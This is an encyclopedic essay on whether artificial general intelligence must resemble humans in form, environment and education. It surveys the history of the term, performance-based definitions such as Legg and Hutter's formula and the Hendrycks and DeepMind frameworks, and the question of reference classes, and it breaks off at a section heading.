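# Whether artificial general intelligence must be human-like in form, environment and education

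## What artificial general intelligence and human-likeness mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad intellectual ability. Most computer programs do one kind of job, such as playing chess, routing parcels or reading X-rays. An AGI could switch between mathematics, contract law and planning a harvest, much as an educated person can. Researchers roughly agree on this but disagree about what else the term requires. Some consider only what a machine can do, while others hold that it must also resemble humans in some way other than ability, perhaps by having a body or by growing up among people who teach it.

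Because of this disagreement, people who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks) qualify as AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think the concept is flawed even in its most coherent version, and ask whether humans are general.

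### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about the arms race that new technologies might set off. Gubrud used the phrase to mean systems that equal or outdo the human brain in "complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

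Gubrud was explicit that such a system need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any other competence that its job does not require. The phrase "complexity and speed" does not quite fit this, because it describes the inside of the machine. Taken literally, it would exclude a system that ran the mine perfectly well on a simpler mechanism than a brain. Gubrud probably did not intend it as a separate test, since he goes on to say that what matters is whether the system can replace human brains at work. He also saw a military advantage in the fact that, unlike a human, the machine and its software could be copied "without a 20-year educational process", though he leaves open how much teaching the first machine would need.

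The term spread only after it was coined a second time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, dates the second coinage to 2001 and credits it to Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, who did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), remembers it as "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, published in 2007, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to "strong AI". He thought the opposite term, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a program as good as the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also liked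 the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Pei Wang recounts in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ambitious projects of the field's early decades missed their declared goals, after which mainstream researchers turned to practical problems and single functions, and talk of "thinking machines" became nearly taboo. People who still had the original goal needed a new name for it.

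Early uses of the term differed somewhat. Gubrud's concerned the work a system could take over, while the 2007 book's also concerned learning and self-direction. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book calls for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and describe a program "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". But they deny that general intelligence has to simulate human intelligence accurately, and they concede that their own list of requirements may be a little too anthropomorphic.

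### Human-level and human-like

A human-level system does as well as people do over some range of tasks. A human-like system shares some further feature with people, such as neurons, hands or a childhood. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a system can have either property without the other. A two-year-old is fully human-like but falls far short of an adult at nearly every intellectual task. An alien that could do any human job after a week's reading would be human-level or better, but might have nothing in common with us in anatomy or upbringing.

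In a talk, Goertzel (2007) said he understood what "human-like" means, but that "human level" is "kind of poorly defined" for a radically non-human intelligence. Such an intelligence might be much better than humans at some tasks and much worse at others. For example, a machine might prove theorems better than any professor but be unable to follow a joke, so no single level would describe its abilities.

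The usual solution is to measure each ability separately and specify which humans the system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten mental faculties and reporting a system's results as the share of a human sample that it outperforms. Their sample would represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school because, they argue, the knowledge needed in real situations usually develops fully only in adulthood and through formal education. Schooling therefore raises the standard a machine has to meet, but the machine does not need to have been schooled itself.

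"Human-level" and "general" also mean different things. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. They take this as one sign that much of human intelligence is fitted to the conditions we evolved in. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences, so human-level AI and AGI are different things. If "general" means "able to do everything", he is right, but then the word may have no use outside theory; Goertzel grants that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Most people who use the term seem to mean something weaker, a breadth about as great as ours. This weaker sense uses humans to set how broad an AGI's abilities must be, but does not require it to resemble them.

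"Human-like" is also vague, because it does not specify which human features count. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers conflate human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, including motivation and emotion. They think that a machine with all of that would probably fear death, and that nobody yet knows how much of it a general intelligence needs.

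### Form, education and environment

A full list of human features would be endless, so it helps to sort them. The mathematician Alan Turing offered a way to do this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while considering how to program a computer. He attributed the state of an adult human mind to three components: its initial state, say at birth; the education it has received; and its other experience.

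Each of Turing's components suggests a condition that someone might place on AGI. The initial state suggests a condition on form, meaning the inner structure and processes of a mind, including what it starts with before any learning. This condition might require something like neurons, or inborn expectations about objects and faces. Education, the second component, suggests a condition that the system learn through human-like teaching and training, with lessons and corrections. Other experience suggests a condition on environment, the world that a system senses and acts in, with or without a physical body. Children fall over, get hungry and watch their parents quarrel, and a mind without any such experience might lack something.

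Turing's items do not exactly match form, environment and education. His first covers only the mind's starting state, whereas form also includes how the mature mind works, and a brain changes as it learns. Education and other experience also overlap, as when a toddler learns to talk at the dinner table. When an argument concerns the whole sequence of experience, taught and untaught, "developmental history" is the better term.

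Turing used the three components to explain how a mind comes about, not to define intelligence. His practical method was to program a child's mind and then teach it. To judge the result, he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The messages are typed so that physical differences don't affect the judgment. Turing counted it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He was not much concerned that a machine being taught might lack legs or eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that teaching can work without some of the usual channels. His test doesn't check directly for any of the three components, and the rest of the argument is about whether that was an oversight or the right choice.

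### Four readings of "must"

The claim that an AGI must have a body can mean at least four things, and evidence that would settle one may not bear on the others.

The claim that an AGI must be human-like can be a claim about what the term "AGI" means. On this reading, a bodiless machine can't be an AGI, whatever its abilities, just as a married man can't be a bachelor. Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition that might support such a claim. A dictionary definition describes how people use a term, so a survey could check it. A working definition sets out how a researcher proposes to use the term, and the researcher can defend it by showing that it gives the work a clear goal. A roboticist could reasonably adopt a working definition that includes a body, but could not then present it as a finding about what bodiless machines are unable to do.

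The claim that artificial general intelligence must be human-like can also be a claim about what is possible. The meaning of the word "water" does not include hydrogen, yet nothing without hydrogen could be water. Perhaps intelligence depends on bodies in a similar way, even if the word's definition does not include them. Someone who thinks that words need grounding, a connection to the things they stand for, and that only sensing and moving can supply it, would hold this view. The claim is very strong because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. One possible counterexample would refute it, even one far beyond present engineering.

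A weaker version of the claim is that no practical route to artificial general intelligence avoids a body. Intelligence without a body could be possible in principle but out of reach in practice if, for example, a machine needed an impossible amount of text to learn the common sense that a child gets from dropping cups. The evidence on this version is the record of projects with and without robots, and the right answer can change as methods do. Turing left the question open. He wrote that one could start a machine on something abstract such as chess, or give it the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things, and he thought people should try both.

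On another reading, a body matters as evidence of intelligence. When a robot cooks dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, its success is hard to explain as the recall of stored answers, and a high mark in a written exam is easier to explain that way. One can therefore want a body in the test without thinking that intelligence consists in having one, and a machine that cannot take the test has not failed it. The imitation game is one-sided in the same way. Turing treated success in it as enough, but granted that a machine might do badly because it thinks in a way "very different from what a man does".

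If nothing could be intelligent without a body, then no engineering route avoids one. The reverse does not follow, because a bodiless intelligence could be possible even if nobody knew how to build it. The claim about the word supports neither of these readings, because it is compatible with a bodiless machine that does everything an embodied one does but is called something else.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how easily these claims can be confused. According to Erika Johnson, who summarised their article for the University of California, they argue that the physicist Stephen Hawking's case shows motor ability should not be a prerequisite for intelligence. He dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, yet his intelligence was undiminished. This argument works well against the view that intelligence partly consists in physical skill. It is much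 weaker against the engineering claim, because Hawking had the use of his limbs through childhood and into his student years, so he had the chance to learn whatever a mind learns from moving about. He also kept his sight and hearing. A machine that never had a body is in a different position from someone who lost movement late.

### Five ways for a machine to resemble a person

The phrase "resembles a human" is as vague as "must". Wang makes it more precise by describing any agent with three sequences, (P, S, A). P is everything the agent perceives over a period, S is the internal states it passes through, and A is its actions. A human is then (P_H, S_H, A_H) and a computer is (P_C, S_C, A_C). Lowercase letters stand for single items, so p_C(i) is what the computer perceives at moment i. The sign ≈ means "is similar to", and a definition of AI amounts to a choice of which parts have to be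 similar. Wang finds five such choices in the field.

Turing's sample of the imitation game includes a convenient test case in arithmetic. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. The mistake is consistent with failing to carry the 1 from the tens column, which comes to 12, to the hundreds column. Suppose H is a person who adds column by column and sometimes forgets to carry, and C is an ordinary calculator program that adds in binary and does not make this mistake. Both get the same page of sums.

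| Kind of similarity | In symbols | In plain words | Does the calculator resemble the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Similar inputs lead through similar inner states to similar outputs | No. Nothing in it goes through the states of a brain |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Inputs and outputs are similar throughout, whatever happens inside | No. It answers at once and never drops a carry |
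| Capability | For some moments i and j: p_C(i) ≈ p_H(j), a_C(i) ≈ a_H(j) | Given a similar problem, it produces a similar solution | Yes, wherever the person adds correctly |
| Function | a_C(i) = f_C(p_C(i)), a_H(j) = f_H(p_H(j)), f_C ≈ f_H | A similar rule leads from problem to solution, even if the two never face the same problem | Yes, if f_H is addition as the person intends it |
| Principle | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H | A similar rule leads from a whole history of experience to a whole course of conduct | No. Experience makes no difference to how it adds |

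To make a calculator behave like a human, a programmer would have to make it worse by adding a delay and an occasional wrong digit. Capability is a looser standard because it compares only solutions to individual problems, so a system's intelligence depends on the set of problems it can solve. That set has to include more than addition, which a calculator can do, since hardly anyone calls a calculator intelligent. A performance-based definition of AGI, which counts only what a system can do, therefore makes the set very wide.

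The entry for function is conditional because it depends on how f_H is defined. If f_H is the rule the person is trying to follow, the calculator matches it exactly. If f_H is what the person actually does, including mistakes, the match is only approximate, and ≈ does not specify how close it must be. Researchers who work on function usually mean the intended rule. They isolate an ability such as planning or learning, specify it, and write an algorithm for it.

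Similarity of principle is the least familiar of the five. When a teacher marks the person's sum wrong and explains the forgotten carry, the person does the next page of sums differently, whereas the calculator does its thousandth sum exactly as it did its first. A program that started out knowing nothing about carrying and learned it from corrections could resemble the person in principle, even if its lessons used other numbers in another order and the two never gave the same answer to anything. Wang's own definition of intelligence, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is based on similarity of principle.

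This notation also covers the three conditions on AGI. Form appears in S and in the rules f and F. Environment and education are both part of P, since an agent also perceives its lessons. Similarity of behaviour requires P_C ≈ P_H, so the machine needs a human-like stream of experience as well as human-like actions. Similarity of capability requires experience to match only in the problem posed at one moment. Similarity of principle allows different experience but constrains what the agent does with it.

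Wang expects designs that serve one kind of similarity to do badly by another. He compares the five kinds to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain is a range from the front and a cliff from the side. He does not regard them as parts of one whole or as routes to the same goal. His best example is brain simulation. He argues that human behaviour depends on the body and experience as well as the brain, so an accurate brain simulation need not produce it, though many people assume it would. One would expect much the same from Turing's list of components.

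### How people make and use language models

Much of the present argument about AGI concerns language models. To make one, developers start with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input into an output, and give the weights random values. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. After trillions of such predictions, the network can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal of grammar and fact. Many models also train on images and sound. Developers then train the model further on example answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming,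 where a computer can check the result and reward success. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone uses the model, it takes in the conversation so far and produces a reply token by token. It can also write a request to a tool, such as a search engine, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model can therefore use whatever the user has told it during a session, but nothing carries over to later sessions unless the software saves notes and feeds them back in, or the company trains a later version on the records.

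In Turing's terms, the initial state of such a system is a network design with random weights, which is not much like a newborn's brain. The text provides both education and other experience, and the two are hard to separate, while the later rounds of training with rewards look more like teaching. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that these models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning", and that there is no detailed account of how their abilities emerged. But people wrote most of the material the models learned from, about a world they had seen and handled.

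The boundary of the agent is also less clear than it looks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and because a bare model would not perform as the product does. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Including or excluding the tools can also change the judgement about similarity of principle. A bare model whose arithmetic is corrected today can do better for the rest of the session, but next week it starts again from the same weights. If it also has a file of saved notes, its answers next week may differ.

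## Definitions that count only performance

A performance-based definition of AGI requires only what Wang calls similarity of capability. A person and a machine that handle the same wide range of problems equally well both qualify, even though the person has a brain and twelve years of schooling and the machine is a room full of processors.

One advantage of defining general intelligence by performance alone is that people can test for it. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a program understands contract law can still agree that it found the unfair clause. Such a definition also leaves open how a system is built. Burnell and colleagues define mental faculties by what a system accomplishes for this reason, which seems wise in a field whose methods change every few years. Performance is also what affects other people. If software surveys a mine as well as the surveyors did, they may lose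 their jobs whether or not the software understands geology.

These are good reasons to adopt a working definition. They don't show that intelligence is only performance, and a critic can still object that a vast table of stored answers would perform well without being intelligent. They also don't settle which kinds of performance count, and researchers disagree a great deal about that.

### Success across all environments

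Legg and Hutter gave the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, took their common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands in for a goal, since the agent does well by finding out what the environment rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

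The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies each V by the weight 2^(−K(μ)) and adds up the results, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

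There are infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 next. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

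Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only three environments. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons always produces a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons to get a reward. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards in this example are invented, and real descriptions would be much longer.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner that remembers its last move |
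|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternating pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Υ | | | 0.001 | 0.244 | 0.281 |

Playing perfect chess adds almost nothing to the chess program's score, and Legg and Hutter likewise rank a very basic learner above the chess computer Deep Blue. A measure of generality should give these results. But if the learner in the last column also became perfect at chess, its score would rise by only 0.001. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this criticism, pointing out that almost every environment has a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100.

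The formula doesn't penalize an agent for using more resources either. Wang includes scarce knowledge and resources in his definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Fast learners do score higher under their formula, though, because an agent that takes a long time to work out an environment misses rewards in the meantime.

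Humans appear nowhere in the formula, and Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric". They wonder whether people would score very high on it, since much of the human brain is devoted to processing input from human sense organs. The drawback is that the measure gives degrees of intelligence but no threshold for AGI. The obvious threshold would be a human's score, but nobody can calculate one, because no program can work out K in general.

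A less obvious problem is that the shortest description of an environment depends on the language used, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. This can matter a lot here, although it hardly matters for many purposes because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. For example, in a language where chess is a built-in command, the K of chess might fall from 10 to 1, while the K values of the button games rise from 2 and 4 to 5 and 7. The chess program would then score 0.5 and the best learner about 0.035.

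Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer could follow, however silly, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On a badly chosen machine, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter regard as perfect scores close to the minimum. One construction puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no more reward once the agent departs from a particular policy, so the best strategy is to follow that policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-invented it. Legg and Hutter had seen a milder form of the problem. They proposed using only simple reference machines and expected the choice to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

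*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a more basic objection, to using Occam's razor to motivate the definition at all. The argument from Occam's razor does seem to have a gap. Preferring simple hypotheses may be good advice for an agent that has to guess, but it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds matters most.

### Doing the work people do

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a more practical standard in 2005, the "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. According to MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Nilsson later loosened the requirement to the potential to automate jobs. The looser version is better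 because a ban on robot barbers, for example, would not stop AI from qualifying as human-level.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives a related definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than Nilsson's because the systems have to do better than people, but lower because they only have to do so at "most" work. "Highly autonomous" can also be read as a description of performance, meaning that the system works without close supervision, rather than as a claim about its inner nature.

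"Most" is ambiguous because it can refer to the number of jobs or to the wages they pay. In an economy of six cleaners who each earn $20,000 and four engineers who each earn $100,000, a system that outperforms only the engineers covers 40% of the jobs but 77% of the wages. The measure also shifts as machines improve, since work that a machine can do for pennies soon stops being worth much. Someone would have to fix the list of jobs and their values as of some date.

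These definitions can also require a machine to have a body of some kind. A machine that can't handle things can't cut hair or lay bricks, so it fails Nilsson's original test. This isn't quite a requirement to be human-like, because the machine needs arms for the job, not for intelligence, and they needn't resemble a human's. Under the Charter, whether a system needs a body at all depends on the economy. A system that does only desk work could qualify if desk work makes up most of the economy's value, but not otherwise, even though its mind would be the same in both cases. That dependence is sensible in a definition of economic impact but strange in a definition of intelligence.

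Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), distinguish intelligence from economic value, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a good argument against using revenue as the test. It is a weaker argument against OpenAI's Charter, which requires success at most of the economy's work, because no phone can do that. OpenAI itself now seems to use the term AGI less. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year are increasingly concerned with the present.

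### Matching people ability by ability

Another approach compares machines with people directly, across a list of mental abilities. Google DeepMind researchers set out an early version in 2023 in their Levels of AGI framework, which graded systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. The grades ran from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "Superhuman". The framework focused on capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think in a human way or be conscious. Physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required. However, an AGI must know when to ask for help and how to learn a new task.

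Burnell and colleagues' framework of March 2026 succeeds that work. Eight of its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer commands), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these at once. A definition can count only performance and still require a system to learn, provided that it tests whether the system picks up something new and not how it does so.

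Examiners would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. An outside party would audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile might show that the system beats 97% of the sample at reasoning but 20% at social cognition. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

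They describe a profile above the human median on all ten faculties as a sign that a system would do well in many real situations. Most people would fall below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1024). Human abilities do go together, so the share is higher. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties and normal distributions, it would be one in eleven.

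Burnell and colleagues offered a plan but no scores, and said that good tests were still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues had already published scores in October 2025. They define an AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took the list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains, made each worth 10 points out of 100, and graded two of OpenAI's language models.

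| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip under constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list; following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
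| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these figures describe models from 2023 and 2025. They still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, such as a name from yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend. A user had to explain everything again in each new conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

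Developers can work around the problem by feeding a model a huge amount of earlier text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. On this point they disagree with Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and arguably with the performance-based approach itself. They say they want to know whether a machine has the underlying narrow abilities that humans have, and they distrust broad tasks that a machine might solve by compensating for a weakness. In Wang's terms, they have moved from similarity of capability towards similarity of function, and they take their list of functions from human psychology.

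Someone who cared only about performance would ask why a machine that relies on excellent notes should get no credit for remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a test that lasted for weeks would expose the weakness, and a rule against using notes would be unnecessary.

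### Adding up uneven scores

GPT-5's 57 is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence doesn't work like that, because a failing faculty holds back the rest. Fourati would use a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are the scores in the n domains, and p sets how far a high score can compensate for a low one. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 under the first, 30 under the second and 18 under the third.

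On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. Their geometric mean is 0, because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is 0. Fourati reports 16, but only after replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1 would have given about 39, so the 16 reflects the choice of replacement more than GPT-5's performance. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, but it is partly arbitrary for the same reason.

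If GPT-5 had scored 30 for storing memories, its ordinary average would have risen by 3 points and its geometric mean from 0 to about 54. That fits the idea of a bottleneck. But merging the storage and retrieval of memories into a single domain, with a score of 20, also raises the geometric mean to about 54, now over nine domains, without any improvement in the model. A stricter average therefore depends more on where one draws the boundaries between faculties, and those boundaries come from studies of people.

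### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues use a performance standard to conclude that there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their reasoning begins with how people judge each other. We judge a new colleague's general intelligence by talking to them and seeing what they can do, without examining their brain, and we grow more confident as their achievements get harder.

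Johnson describes the levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. At the level of the Turing test, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had met the first two levels by February 2026. It would be odd to require a revolutionary discovery of a machine before granting it the kind of intelligence we grant to everybody else, since very few people have made one.

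Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 little more than halfway to AGI a few months before, but the two groups could agree on every fact and still reach these different conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues require mastery of all ten domains, so a serious gap in any one of them disqualifies a system. Chen and colleagues treat achievements as accumulating evidence, which a gap weakens but does not necessarily overturn.

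Most of us would say that a person who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury is still generally intelligent. This favours Chen and colleagues' view if we use the words in their ordinary sense. But we wouldn't expect that person to run a construction site, so anyone who wants "AGI" to mark the point at which machines can take over most human work has reason to prefer the stricter rule.

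### Which humans?

A standard such as "human-level" needs a reference class, the group of humans used for comparison, and the definitions differ on which group that is. The Charter specifies only "humans", while the Levels of AGI framework uses adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult, but add that full marks would mean mastery of every domain they test, which is much more than a college degree requires.

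Whether a program counts as highly capable can depend on whom it is compared with. For example, a program could translate Finnish contracts into English better than 99% of adults, nearly all of whom know no Finnish, but worse than four out of five professional translators.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" fails as a definition because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and the tools available to them, and there is no official list of tasks on which to compare them. Majumdar holds that anyone who calls a system an AGI must specify a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Without all of these, on this view, the claim is undefined rather than false.

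A defender can accept most of this. Burnell and colleagues' protocol already supplies much of what Majumdar asks for, and stipulation can make a vague standard precise. Majumdar also proves that a system can lose its status as AGI after a tiny change in the mix of tasks. Simple versions of this result are familiar. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and a system succeeds at all written tasks and fails at all tasks that involve video. It passes when video makes up 5% of the mix and fails at 5.1%. Universities also fail students by a single mark, and people don't conclude from this that degrees are undefined.

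The objection does show that one can't use one reference class to decide whether a machine counts as AGI and then quietly switch to another when drawing consequences. The median adult knows little medicine, so beating that adult at it is a minor achievement and no reason to think a machine could replace doctors. To judge that, one should compare the machine with doctors. A broad sample of people is a better comparison for judging whether a machine has the breadth of an ordinary human mind, since specialists would set the bar far too high.

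A definition of intelligence that leaves humans out still requires choosing a standard. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, requires choosing a reference machine. People at least have reasons to care about the human standard.

### Tests made for people

Several of these definitions borrow tests from psychology and education. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that the designers of such tests assume that test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. Definitions that rely on these tests may therefore implicitly require AI to be human-like.

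A test designed for people can be too easy for a machine. A person who does well on thirty unfamiliar puzzles will probably do well on other puzzles and many other tasks, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer with only specialized routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. The same concern applies to the evidence that Chen and colleagues rely on, since an olympiad medal is better evidence of a teenager's other abilities than of a machine's.

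Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the tendency of abilities to rise and fall together, not to how many abilities someone has. Krakauer treated 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking a battery of tests. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies.

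Relying on a few tests would be a mistake, even though language models appear more uniform than we are. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and they learn from much the same text, which by itself would make scores rise together, as Krakauer recognises. The pattern also seems to be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, though the later group contains only four models. It is safer to test each faculty with many private tasks in varied formats, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise examiners to rephrase questions and not to confuse solving a particular set of examples with being able to do the task.

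Human tests can also be too hard for a machine for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for a voice that sounds "natural and not robotic", so a machine that spoke clearly and sensibly but in a monotone would lose points. This is a human-likeness condition in the strict sense, though a small one, since voice counts for 3 points out of 100. The example questions are also in English and cover topics such as American history, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not culturally neutral. Examiners could remove features like these without changing the basic idea of the definition.

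Tests that count only performance can also favor education, though less obviously. Answering a question about the Congress of Vienna takes prior knowledge, which a machine could get from scanned books instead of a classroom. Legg and Hutter call most standard intelligence tests "static" because they measure what someone knows and can solve now, so a quick learner with little education may seem unintelligent. They are more interested in "dynamic" tests, in which the examiner sets a problem, gives feedback on the attempt, and sees whether the next attempt is better. Testing people this way takes a lot of an examiner's time and leaves room for bias, but a program can give the test to machines. A dynamic test still counts only performance, but it includes improvement during the test.

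## Definitions that count how a system learns

Some researchers go further than dynamic tests and define intelligence by how a system improves, so two systems with the same score can differ in intelligence. People often judge each other this way. If two students get the same mark in Latin, one after a month and the other after six years, most teachers would call the first the better learner. They would reconsider if they heard that she grew up speaking Italian, because that would have made Latin easier for her to learn.

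### Skill-acquisition efficiency

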